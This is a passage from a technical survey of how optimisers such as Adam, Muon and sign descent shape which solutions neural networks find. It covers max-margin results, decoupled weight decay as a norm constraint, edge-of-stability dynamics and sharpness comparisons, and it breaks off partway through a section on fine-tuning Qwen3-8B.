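Wadia and colleagues found that whitening hurt performance more than the linear theory requires. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 to a fixed training accuracy, and a 20% gap in performance between whitened and raw data remained even at the largest dataset size. A small convolutional network trained with an undamped second-order method reached a lower training loss than gradient descent but a higher test loss. With moderate damping, the same method beat gradient descent on both test loss and speed, so their evidence counts against undamped preconditioning, not preconditioning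 in general.

Wilson and colleagues also compared optimisers on real tasks. On CIFAR-10 the best test error was 7.65% for SGD and 9.60% for the best adaptive method, but SGD also ended with better training performance, so implicit bias may not explain the gap. Their parsing experiment is better evidence for implicit bias, because Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst score on held-out data. They tuned only the learning rate and its schedule and left the other settings at their defaults.

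*How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (Yoshida and Nitanda, 2025) is the most direct test of alignment in networks. They preconditioned the first layer with the training covariance raised to a power $p$. Setting $p=0$ gives gradient descent, $p=-1$ equalises all directions, and $p=-2$ favours the directions in which the inputs vary least. In one synthetic task the label depended only on the highest-variance direction out of ten, and in another only on the lowest. They trained two-layer networks on 200 noisy examples for 10,000 steps. Values of $p$ near 0 gave the lowest test error in the first task and values near $-2$ in the second, and the difference in error grew with the noise.

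Here the training covariance has full rank, so $P$ could not have changed the final solution in linear regression. But the network has far more weights than examples, so it can fit the examples in many ways. Weight decay is an unlikely explanation because, with their coefficient of $10^{-6}$ and learning rate of 0.01, decoupled decay would shrink the weights by about 0.01% over the run. Unequal fitting is harder to rule out because they compared the models after the same number of steps rather than at the same training loss.

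Yoshida and Nitanda also tested optimisers on shifted data. They added faint noise to MNIST digits, with a different pattern for each class, so that a network could recognise the class from either the digit or the noise. All seven optimisers scored near the maximum on ordinary validation images. Gradient descent did better than the second-order methods when the noise no longer matched the label, but worse when the digit no longer matched the label. K-FAC's results differed most from those of gradient descent, while Adam's were fairly similar.

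In their last experiment, Yoshida and Nitanda trained the network on one synthetic task, froze the first layer, and retrained only the second layer on another task, whose signal lay at the opposite end of the spectrum. The best preconditioner for the first task was usually not the best for the second. Whichever task came first, $p=-1$ transferred best, presumably because training with it had not left out any direction that the new task needed. They see this as a reason to consider second-order methods for pretraining. However, their evidence comes from a two-layer network on synthetic data, and they say that their argument is not a formal proof.

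## Which norms normalised updates keep small

In linear regression with a fixed preconditioner $P$, training finds the perfect fit with the smallest $P^{-1}$-norm. This result does not carry over directly to Adam and Muon, because their $P$ changes with every gradient. But their updates have a nearly fixed size when measured in the right norm. Without weight decay, that norm replaces the $P^{-1}$-norm in influencing which solution training finds. Decoupled weight decay also limits the size of the weights in that norm.

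### Steepest descent under a chosen norm

Let $G$ be the gradient for one weight matrix $W$. Among all updates $D$ whose norm is at most one, steepest descent takes the one that lowers the loss fastest:

$$D = \arg\max_{\|D\|\le 1}\ \langle G, D\rangle, \qquad W \leftarrow W-\eta D,$$

where $\langle G,D\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, analyse this whole family of methods.

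The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, gives $D=G/\|G\|_F$, which is gradient descent with a fixed step length. Under the largest-entry norm, every entry of $D$ can independently reach $+1$ or $-1$, so $D=\mathrm{sign}(G)$. Under the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, every singular value of $D$ can reach one, so $D=UV^\top$, which is Muon's update without momentum.

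Adam belongs with the largest-entry norm. If its two running averages had no memory, then $m=g$ and $\sqrt v=|g|$, and the update would be exactly the sign of the gradient. With memory, Adam is a smoothed version of sign descent.

### The margin, and why each optimiser has its own

Suppose a linear classifier can label every training example correctly. The cross-entropy loss then has no minimum, because making the weights larger always lowers it further. The weights grow without end, and what matters is the direction in which they grow. For labels $y_i=\pm1$ and inputs $X_i$ in matrix form, the margin of $W$ is

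$$\gamma(W)=\min_i\ \frac{y_i\langle X_i,W\rangle}{\|W\|},$$

the score of the worst-classified example per unit of weight norm. Each choice of norm gives a different margin, and usually a different best direction.

Take a single training example with a positive label and input $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$, whose singular values are 4 and 2. The gradient always points along this matrix, so $W$ grows from zero along a fixed direction that depends on the optimiser:

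| Optimiser | Direction of $W$ | Frobenius margin | Spectral margin | Largest-entry margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$ | **4.47** | 5.00 | 6.67 |
| Muon (exact) | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 4.24 | **6.00** | 6.00 |
| Sign descent | $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 4.00 | 4.00 | **8.00** |

Each optimiser's model has the largest margin in that optimiser's norm. The three models' predictions can also differ on new data. For the input $\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$, gradient descent and Muon predict a positive label and sign descent predicts a negative one.

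A short argument shows why this holds for any number of examples. Let the loss be the average of $e^{-z_i}$ with $z_i=y_i\langle X_i,W\rangle$, start from $W=0$ and take very small steps. Let $\gamma^*$ be the largest possible margin and $V$ the weights of norm one that achieve it. Moving along $V$ would raise every $z_i$ at a rate of at least $\gamma^*$, so the loss would shrink at a relative rate of at least $\gamma^*$. Steepest descent is at least as fast as moving along $V$. Once the learning rates add up to $T$, the loss is therefore at most $e^{-\gamma^*T}$. No single example can contribute more than the whole loss, so $z_i\ge\gamma^*T-\log n$ for all $n$ examples. The norm of $W$ is at most $T$, which gives

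$$\gamma(W)\ \ge\ \gamma^*-\frac{\log n}{T}.$$

The margin approaches its maximum as $T$ grows, but the bound converges slowly. It guarantees 90% of the maximum margin only once $\gamma^*T$ reaches $10\log n$, when the loss is already below $n^{-10}$, or $10^{-30}$ with 1,000 examples. Training may get close to the maximum much sooner, but this argument guarantees nothing about the margin of a classifier that stops at a loss of 0.01.

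### What the theorems cover

The argument leaves out the curvature of the loss, which adds an error of order $\eta^2$ at each step. The published theorems therefore assume a learning rate that decays to zero, so that these errors become negligible next to $T$, but slowly enough that $T$ grows without limit. A learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ satisfies both conditions, but a schedule that reaches zero at a fixed final step fails the second because $T$ is then finite.

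In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved that Adam converges to the maximum largest-entry margin in two-class logistic regression. Gradient descent converges to the maximum Euclidean margin instead. They assume full-batch gradients, no zero entries in the first gradient, $\beta_1\le\beta_2$ for the decay rates of Adam's two averages, and no stability constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator. Fan and colleagues extended the result to many classes and proved that spectral descent maximises the spectral margin. With a suitable schedule, their bound on the gap to the maximum margin shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ for sign and spectral descent (up to logarithmic factors) and like $t^{-1/3}$ for Adam.

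*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) gives the best result so far for networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. Gronich and Vardi show that Adam tends towards the largest-entry margin and that Muon tends towards a margin whose norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. This is weaker than the result for the linear case, because the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, but may not be the maximum.

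Their assumptions are also stronger. The learning rate must fall faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, which for $L=4$ means faster than $t^{-3/4}$. They take the limit of infinitely small steps, use exact orthogonalisation for Muon, and assume that the weights converge in direction and that the limiting direction has a positive margin. The network must be smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU activations but allows squared ReLU. For ReLU networks they need an additional condition, which appeared to fail in their ReLU runs. When they trained small networks on MNIST to a loss of $10^{-8}$, the margins matched the theory.

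One of their results concerns "Muon" as people usually run it, with Adam on the parameters that are not hidden matrices. If the two learning rates follow the same schedule, the combined method favours a small value of

$$\max\Big\{\tfrac{\eta_{\rm Adam}}{\eta_{\rm Muon}}\,\max_k\|W_k\|_{\rm spectral},\ \ \|u\|_{\rm largest\ entry}\Big\},$$

where the $W_k$ are Muon's matrices and $u$ contains the other parameters. With a learning rate of 0.0003 for Adam and 0.02 for Muon, the ratio is 0.015. Someone who retunes only one of the two learning rates has therefore also changed the implicit bias, even with weight decay off.

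None of these theorems covers language-model pretraining, because softmax attention is not homogeneous and text is not separable. The same opening words can continue in different ways, so the loss cannot approach zero. The theorems are most relevant to classifiers that train for many passes, well after they label every training example correctly.

### Muon as people run it

The theorems for Adam omit its stability constant $\epsilon$, and including it changes the limit. Once the gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, the denominator is effectively constant and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, Adam with a stability constant moved first towards the largest-entry margin and later towards the Euclidean one. The default value is $10^{-8}$, and Zhang and colleagues omit the constant because people seldom train long enough for it to matter.

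Muon has the same weakness, as Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, showed in October 2026. Before the Newton–Schulz rounds, the standard code divides the gradient by $\|G\|_F+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon=10^{-7}$. As the gradient vanishes, this division makes all the singular values tiny. Near zero, each round just multiplies a singular value by 3.4445, so five rounds multiply it by about 485. The update becomes

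$$D\approx \frac{485}{\epsilon}\,G ,$$

which is gradient descent with a very large learning rate. Wu and colleagues prove that the remaining errors have a finite sum. Muon's weights therefore stay within a bounded distance of those from gradient descent while both grow without limit, and both end up at the maximum Frobenius margin. The result also holds with momentum.

Removing the constant $\epsilon$ does not restore the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues consider a single example with input $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. The weights that maximise the Frobenius margin have diagonal entries in the ratio 2, while those that maximise the spectral margin have a ratio of 1. With $\epsilon=0$, five rounds of Muon's polynomial give a ratio of about 0.62, so the weaker direction gets the larger weight. More rounds don't fix this, because the polynomial's outputs never settle at one. The slower polynomial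 $1.5x-0.5x^3$ does converge to one, and Wu and colleagues use it to recover the spectral margin by letting the number of rounds grow with the logarithm of the step number. Their schedule would use 69 rounds at step one million.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the gradient. By the linear approximation above, Muon fully becomes gradient descent only when $\|G\|_F$ is about a thousandth of $\epsilon$, or $10^{-10}$. Pretraining gradients are far larger, so Muon's updates there remain roughly orthogonal. The proof covers only full-batch linear classification without weight decay, and for the logistic loss with unit-norm inputs and the default settings, it requires a learning rate below about $10^{-9}$. That condition looks stricter than necessary, since Wu and colleagues' simulations with the exponential loss used a learning rate of 0.05 and still drifted to the Frobenius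 ratio, sooner with a larger $\epsilon$. Both $\epsilon$ and the gradient norm are worth logging when testing a claim about Muon's spectral bias on a classifier with near-zero loss.

### Noise from mini-batches

Most of these theorems use the gradient over the whole training set. Normalising small-batch gradients is different, because the average of normalised gradients is not the normalised average gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives an example with two training points where sign descent fails completely.

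The first point is $(1,-\delta)$ in class 1 and the second is $(\delta,-1)$ in class 2, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Both have the signs $(+,-)$. With one example per batch, the first point adds $\eta(1,-1)$ to the weights for class 1 and subtracts it from the weights for class 2, and the second point does the reverse. Training from zero can therefore reach only multiples of a single weight pattern. If the multiple is positive, only the first point can be classified correctly, and if it is negative, only the second can. Averaging over the full batch preserves the difference in magnitude between 1 and $\delta$, so the first step classifies both points correctly.

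Momentum helps because it averages gradients before the normalisation. Li and colleagues prove that with momentum $\beta$ and $m$ batches per pass, the margin reaches at least

$$\gamma^*-2(1-\beta)\,m(m^2-1)\,R,$$

where $R$ bounds the sum of the absolute features of any example. Since $\gamma^*$ can't exceed $2R$, this guarantee is empty in most realistic cases. With ten batches per pass and $\beta=0.95$, it subtracts $99R$. Practice is kinder than the bound. In their experiment with ten batches per pass and $\beta=0.99$, normalised SGD came close to the full-batch solution, although the bound is empty there too. They also prove that variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient with a full gradient from the start of the pass, restores the full-batch margin for any batch size.

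When a linear classifier is trained with one example per batch and no momentum, each gradient has a single nonzero singular value. Setting that value to one is the same as dividing the gradient by its Frobenius norm, so the spectral norm has no role. Li and colleagues analysed a dataset in which every input points along its own class's axis but the lengths differ. The final direction depended on how many examples each class had and not on the lengths, unlike any maximum-margin solution.

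Adam can also lose its bias towards the largest-entry margin when batches are small. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean margin. In this setting, Adam's denominator averages the squares of single-example gradients, which differs from the square of the average gradient. The same paper proves that Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, converges to the largest-entry margin at any batch size. Adam's resemblance to sign descent is therefore not enough to predict its implicit bias when batches are small.

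### Weight decay as a limit on the norm

With decoupled decay, the update is

$$W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)W_t-\eta D_t,\qquad \|D_t\|\le1 .$$

Assume $\eta\lambda\le1$. The triangle inequality gives $\|W_{t+1}\|\le(1-\eta\lambda)\|W_t\|+\eta$, and subtracting $1/\lambda$ from both sides gives

$$\|W_{t+1}\|-\frac1\lambda\ \le\ (1-\eta\lambda)\Big(\|W_t\|-\frac1\lambda\Big).$$

If the norm starts at or below $1/\lambda$, it stays there. If it starts above, the excess is multiplied by at most $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. The proof doesn't depend on the loss or on how $D_t$ was computed, so the result also holds for noisy gradients. The proof works in any norm, and if the updates have norm at most $b$, the bound becomes $b/\lambda$.

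For $\lambda=0.1$ the limit is 10, and for $\lambda=1.6$ it is 0.625. A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix that starts with independent random entries of standard deviation 0.02 has a spectral norm of about 1.26 and a largest entry of about 0.1. With $\lambda=0.1$, the matrix is inside both Muon's limit on the spectral norm and sign descent's limit on the largest entry. With $\lambda=1.6$, it is well inside sign descent's limit, but its spectral norm is twice Muon's limit. At a learning rate of 0.02, Muon would remove 99% of the excess within about 140 steps, regardless of the data.

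No entry of a matrix can be larger than its spectral norm, so a matrix that meets Muon's limit also meets sign descent's at the same $\lambda$. The reverse is false. For $\lambda=0.1$, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with every entry equal to 10 meets sign descent's limit, but its spectral norm is 10,000, which exceeds Muon's limit.

The limit depends on the implementation. Muon's Newton–Schulz rounds can return singular values up to about 1.2, which raises the limit from 10 to 12. Liu and colleagues' scaling of the update raises it by another factor of 12.8 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, derive the matching bound for the Frobenius norm. Once the effect of the starting weights has faded, it is $\sqrt r/\lambda$, where $r$ is the highest rank of any update.

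### Where training comes to rest under the limit

A bound on the norm doesn't yet say which weights training finds within it. Rewriting the update helps:

$$W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t+\eta\lambda\,\Big(-\frac{D_t}{\lambda}\Big).$$

Each step moves the weights part of the way to $-D_t/\lambda$, a point on the boundary of the allowed region. Steepest descent chooses the boundary point where the linear approximation of the loss is lowest. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1950s method for minimising a function inside a convex region. Xie and Li (2024) prove the equivalence for every norm in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, and *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits Sfyraki and Wang with the version for Muon with noisy gradients.

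So decoupled decay turns the training problem into

$$\text{minimise } L(W)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|W\|\le\frac1\lambda .$$

This is a different kind of regularisation from a squared penalty, as a single weight with loss $\frac12(w-3)^2$ shows. The values below are where training settles as the learning rate decays:

| | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=1.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sign descent, decoupled decay | 3.00 | 0.625 |
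| Sign descent, L2 penalty | 2.73 | 1.15 |
| Gradient descent, either kind | 2.73 | 1.15 |

With $\lambda=0.1$, sign descent reaches the unpenalised minimum at 3, because it is inside the limit of 10. Decay still pulls the weight down at every step, but the sign of the gradient pushes it up slightly more often than down, which cancels the decay. With $\lambda=1.6$, the limit is below 3, so the weight stops at the limit. A squared penalty moves the solution at any $\lambda>0$.

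Xie and Li prove that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of this problem with the largest-entry norm, and to the constrained minimum if the loss is convex. They assume full-batch gradients, $\beta_1\le\beta_2$, and learning rates that never increase and sum to infinity. The proof is difficult because a single Adam update can exceed 1. With the default $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, a large gradient after a run of near-zero gradients gives an update of about 3.2. Xie and Li show that the average update stays close enough to 1 if $\beta_1=\beta_2$ or if $\eta\lambda$ is much smaller than $1-\beta_2$.

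They tested this on a two-layer transformer trained in full batches on the Penn Treebank, a small text dataset. With $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the largest weight stayed within the limits of 1 and 0.5, respectively, both when $\beta_1=\beta_2$ and when $\beta_2=0.95$. Without decay, it kept growing. With the default $\beta$s, AdamW exceeded the limit, as the condition predicts, because $\eta\lambda$ was larger than $1-\beta_2$.

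*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that Muon converges to a KKT point of the spectral-norm-constrained problem. The proof assumes exact orthogonalisation, a smooth loss and learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. The analysis also shows that if the final gradient has rank $r$, at least $r$ singular values of the final weight matrix $W$ equal $1/\lambda$. If the gradient has full rank, all of them do, and $W$ is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. In that case, decay has flattened the spectrum of the weights as well as limiting their size.

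### How often the limit matters

In ordinary training the weights may stay far below the limit of $1/\lambda$, because reaching it would require the updates to keep pointing the same way for about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. If the updates were independent and random in direction, the weights would level off at roughly $\sqrt{\eta\lambda/2}$ of the limit in the Frobenius norm. At a learning rate of 0.02, that is 3% for $\lambda=0.1$ and 13% for $\lambda=1.6$.

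Gradient noise also changes the kind of regularisation. Suppose one entry of the gradient has mean $\mu$ and noise with standard deviation $s$. Adam's average update is then about $\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+s^2}$, and decay balances it when $\lambda w=-\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+s^2}$. When the noise is small, the weight settles close to the limit of $\pm1/\lambda$. When the noise dominates, the condition becomes $\mu+\lambda s\,w=0$, which is what a squared penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}s\,w^2$ would give. This is the $P^{-1}$-norm penalty of the previous section, since $P$ is then nearly constant at $1/s$. AdamW's decay can therefore act as a hard limit on some weights and a soft penalty on others in the same run. Xie and Li likewise expect that weights won't reach $1/\lambda$ under heavy gradient noise.

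Only normalised updates have this limit. K-FAC and natural gradient take larger steps when the gradient is larger, so no value of $\lambda$ gives them a limit known in advance. SOAP is an intermediate case because it bounds the entries of the update in rotated coordinates that change during training. Rotation preserves the Frobenius norm, so for an $m\times n$ matrix SOAP's limit is about $\sqrt{mn}/\lambda$ in that norm.

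### Why the two effects do not add

On separable data, decay and implicit bias lead to the same place. Suppose training reaches the constrained minimum of the exponential loss used earlier. The maximum-margin weights, scaled up to the limit, have a loss of at most $e^{-\gamma^*/\lambda}$, so the constrained minimum is at least as low. By the same steps as before, its margin satisfies

$$\gamma(W)\ \ge\ \gamma^*-\lambda\log n .$$

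This is the same bound as for training without decay, with $1/\lambda$ in place of $T$. Decay with $\lambda=0.1$ gives the same guarantee as undecayed training whose learning rates add up to 10. In both cases the solution approaches the maximum margin in the optimiser's norm.

Without weight decay, Muon therefore still favours a small spectral norm and Adam still favours small entries. Adding decay limits the size of the weights in the norm each optimiser already favours. In the example with input $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$, decoupled decay stops the weights from growing but does not change any of the three directions in the table. At convergence, an L2 penalty would give all three optimisers gradient descent's direction.

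Weight decay limits the largest entry of a weight matrix under AdamW and the largest singular value under Muon. The usual way to separate the effects of the optimiser and decay is to train with each optimiser, with and without decay, but this assumes that decay does the same thing in every run. A gain that appears only when Muon and decay are used together could come from the spectral limit itself. Imposing the same spectral limit on the weights of an AdamW run would test that explanation directly.

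## Whether preconditioned optimisers settle where the loss is flatter

Another proposed bias concerns the shape of the loss around the weights, rather than their size. Suppose the test loss, as a function of the weights, looks like the training loss shifted slightly sideways. At a minimum with curvature $S$, a shift of $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\frac12 S\delta^2$. A shift of 0.1 raises it by 0.01 where the curvature is 2 and by 1 where it is 200, so a flat minimum should do better on new data than a sharp one. If preconditioned optimisers end at flatter minima, they could regularise without weight decay.

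The usual measure of flatness is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$ (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss). Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

### The stability limit

Take a single weight with loss $\frac12 Sx^2$. Each step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta S)\,x_t .$$

If $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the multiplier $1-\eta S$ is below $-1$, and the weight overshoots the minimum by more at each step. With $\eta=0.01$ the limit is 200. At $S=150$ the multiplier is $-0.5$ and training converges. At $S=210$ it is $-1.1$, and after 50 steps the weight is about 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

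With a preconditioner, the multiplier becomes $I-\eta PH$, so the limit of $2/\eta$ applies to the largest eigenvalue of $PH$ rather than $H$. If $P$ is 0.01 in a direction with a raw curvature of 10,000, the preconditioned curvature is 100. A learning rate of 0.01 is stable there, although gradient descent at the same rate would diverge. A preconditioned optimiser can therefore settle at a much higher raw sharpness than gradient descent.

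### How oscillation lowers curvature

Sharpness tends to rise while a neural network trains. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a small vision transformer by gradient descent with $\eta=0.01$, and its sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate and the loss rose. The network then moved to a region where the sharpness was below 200 again, rather than diverging.

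A loss with two weights, $\frac12 yx^2$ with $y>0$, shows why. Here $y$ is the curvature in the $x$ direction. If $x$ swings between $+a$ and $-a$, its own gradient averages to zero, but the gradient for $y$ is $\frac12x^2$, which is positive on both sides. Every step therefore lowers $y$ by $\frac12\eta a^2$. Bouncing between the walls of a valley carries the weights to where the valley is wider. More generally, if the swings have mean square $\sigma^2$, the average gradient is

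$$\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S ,$$

which is the gradient of the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. Cohen and colleagues turn this into a differential equation for the path with the oscillations averaged out, which they call a central flow. They set $\sigma^2$ to the one value that keeps the sharpness at its limit. The resulting paths closely tracked the real ones on six small architectures.

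Gradient descent is biased towards flatter regions even without preconditioning. A higher learning rate $\eta$ lowers its sharpness limit of $2/\eta$ and confines it to flatter regions. Adaptive methods differ in how this bias affects speed.

RMSProp is Adam without momentum. Cohen and colleagues first analyse a simplified version with a single step size, $\eta/\sqrt{\nu}$, where $\nu$ is a running average of the squared gradient norm. Oscillations enlarge the gradient, which raises $\nu$ and shortens the step until it equals $2/S$, the longest stable step. The central flow is then

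$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\frac{2}{S}\Big[\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\Big].$$

The learning rate $\eta$ no longer sets the step length and affects only $\sigma^2$. If $\nu$ depends only on the current gradient, the update is fully normalised, and the weights alternate between two points $\eta$ apart. Each point is $\eta/2$ from their average, so $\sigma^2=\eta^2/4$. Raising $\eta$ strengthens the penalty, which lowers $S$ and so allows longer steps. Cohen and colleagues call this "acceleration via regularization".

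To test this, they ran a second flow with the same step-size rule but no penalty on curvature. The flow with the penalty was slower at first. Over a longer run, the flow without the penalty fell behind because it entered sharper regions, where it had to take shorter steps. Full RMSProp, which has a step size $s_i$ for each weight, showed the same long-run pattern on a small image network. When the learning rate $\eta$ is large and the memory is short, RMSProp's step sizes minimise $\sum_i 1/s_i$ among those that keep training stable, and the penalty moves the weights to regions where that sum can be even smaller.

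This is the most direct argument that one process both speeds training and regularises it. None of the update rules includes weight decay, so decay cannot explain the lower curvature. But Cohen and colleagues measured the benefit only as lower training loss, and they deliberately did not study generalisation. If flatness does help on new data, the same process in RMSProp causes both the speed and the regularisation, so removing one would remove the other. The analysis is also heuristic and covers only full-batch training without momentum. It loses accuracy at high learning rates and with ReLU activations, and it is often less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error.

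### Muon above the limit

The limit on preconditioned curvature does not seem to hold for Muon. Momentum $\mu$ raises this limit to $(2+2\mu)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or 380 for $\mu=0.9$ and $\eta=0.01$. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a small fully connected network on full batches of CIFAR-10 images, without weight decay. Muon's preconditioned curvature went above the limit, but the loss did not diverge.

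They suspect that Muon's steps line up poorly with the directions of highest preconditioned curvature. The derivation of the limit also assumes that $P$ barely changes from one step to the next. That is reasonable for Adam, which averages over many steps, but Muon recomputes $P$ from the current momentum at every step. Cohen and colleagues expect their analysis of RMSProp to fail for the same reason when it averages over very few steps.

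One can instead measure curvature in the optimiser's own norm, as the largest value of $d^\top Hd$ over steps $d$ of norm one. For the $P^{-1}$-norm this gives the preconditioned curvature again. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, use such a generalised sharpness and find that it oscillates around or above $2/\eta$ under spectral descent. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) proves that a single sharp threshold exists only when the norm comes from an inner product, as the $P^{-1}$-norm does. With other norms, the optimiser can converge from some starting points and diverge from others at the same learning rate. We therefore cannot infer from Muon's learning rate how flat its solution will be.

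### The kind of sharpness Adam reduces

Mini-batches and noisy labels also make the weights jitter. In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) analyse training after the loss has become small, when the weights drift along a surface of equally good fits. They prove that, with label noise, Adam lowers $\sum_i\sqrt{H_{ii}}$, the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Earlier work had shown that SGD lowers the plain sum, $\sum_i H_{ii}$.

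A rough calculation explains the square root. Label noise gives the gradient a covariance proportional to $H$. The weights then scatter around the surface with a covariance proportional to the preconditioner $P$, which adds a penalty proportional to $\mathrm{tr}(PH)$. For SGD, $P=I$, so the penalty is proportional to $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Adam divides by the typical size of each gradient entry, so its $P_{ii}$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{H_{ii}}$. Weighting the gradient of $H_{ii}$ by $1/\sqrt{H_{ii}}$ gives the gradient of $\sqrt{H_{ii}}$, up to a constant factor, so Adam in effect penalises $\sqrt{H_{ii}}$.

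Suppose two solutions fit the data perfectly, one with diagonal curvatures of 4 and 4 and the other with 9 and 0. SGD favours the first because its curvatures have the smaller sum (8 against 9). Adam favours the second because the square roots of its curvatures have the smaller sum (3 against 4). Each optimiser therefore reaches the solution that is flatter by its own measure but sharper by the other's.

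Adam's measure favours solutions whose curvature is concentrated in a few weights. In a sparse regression problem, where most of the true coefficients are zero, Adam recovered the coefficients from less data than SGD. It had no advantage in deep matrix factorisation, where the true solution has low rank but need not be sparse. So the benefit depends on the task, as it did in linear regression. The theory does not include weight decay. The drift takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps, or about a million for $\eta=0.001$.

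Without gradient noise, the effect may even reverse. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Cattaneo and colleagues, who argued that full-batch Adam moves towards higher sharpness when $\beta_1<\beta_2$, as in the default settings. That analysis covers a shorter stretch of training.

### Sharpness can change when the model does not

Comparing the sharpness of two trained networks can be misleading, because rescaling the weights can change the sharpness without changing any prediction, as Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017. For the model $f(x)=abx$ with loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, all weights with $ab=1$ fit perfectly and compute the same function, but the sharpness there is $a^2+b^2$. It is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,\,0.1)$. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.05$, gradient descent is stable at the first point and unstable at the second. The difference in sharpness therefore affects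 training, but it cannot affect how well the two solutions predict new data.

Weight decay makes the problem worse. If a normalisation layer follows a weight matrix, halving the matrix leaves the output unchanged and quadruples the curvature with respect to its entries. Two runs that differ only in their decay can therefore differ in sharpness and still make the same predictions. (The effect of the weight norm on step size comes up in a later section.)

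Adaptive sharpness partly solves this problem by measuring how far the loss can rise when each weight may change in proportion to its own size. In the example, raising both $a$ and $b$ by 1% raises $ab$ by about 2% at either solution, so the two are equally sharp by this measure.

Čović and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, after tuning each optimiser with at least 128 trials:

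| Adaptive sharpness | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 0.82 | 2.06 | 1.93 |
| Learning rate falling linearly to the end | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The schedule reversed the ranking, with Muon the flattest at a constant learning rate and the sharpest at a falling one. Even so, Muon's best variant had the highest validation accuracy under the falling schedule, 94% against 92% for SGD and Adam. At a constant rate, sharper runs of the same optimiser had a wider gap between training and validation accuracy, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.69. But Muon's gap was not correspondingly smaller than the other optimisers', and the correlation disappeared under the falling schedule. Judging by the variants' names, Muon also used decoupled weight decay while SGD and Adam used an L2 penalty, so the optimisers differed in more than $P$.

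### The case that second-order methods find sharper minima

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SASSHA*, argue that approximate second-order methods generalise worse than SGD because they converge to sharper minima. They compared SGD with Shampoo and with AdaHessian and Sophia-H, two methods that precondition with an estimate of the Hessian's diagonal. These are their results for an image classifier, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-100:

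| Optimiser | Sharpness | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 265 | 1.260 | 69.3% |
| AdaHessian | 11,992 | 1.377 | 68.1% |
| Sophia-H | 22,797 | 1.463 | 67.8% |
| Shampoo | 436,374 | 1.386 | 64.1% |

Accuracy falls as sharpness rises, but validation loss does not consistently rise with it. Shampoo has a lower loss than Sophia-H, although its sharpness is 19 times as high. These are all raw sharpness values, so the rescaling objection applies to them. The stability limit also allows high raw curvature when $P$ is small in the sharp directions. The comparison does not match the models on training loss either.

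Their own optimiser, SASSHA, is better evidence. It also preconditions with an estimate of the Hessian's diagonal, but it computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which penalises sharpness directly. It reached a sharpness of 107 and an accuracy of 72.1%. A preconditioned method can therefore find flat minima and generalise well, though here the flatness came from an explicit penalty rather than from the preconditioner.

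### Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with Muon and AdamW

The most relevant measurement on a large language model gave the opposite result. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on four customer datasets. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 16. They searched a separate grid of learning rates for each optimiser and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

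They estimated the trace of the Fisher matrix rather than the largest eigenvalue. Each estimate used 64 sampled tokens. The trace equals that of the Hessian if the model's predictions match the data distribution, and is otherwise a proxy for it.

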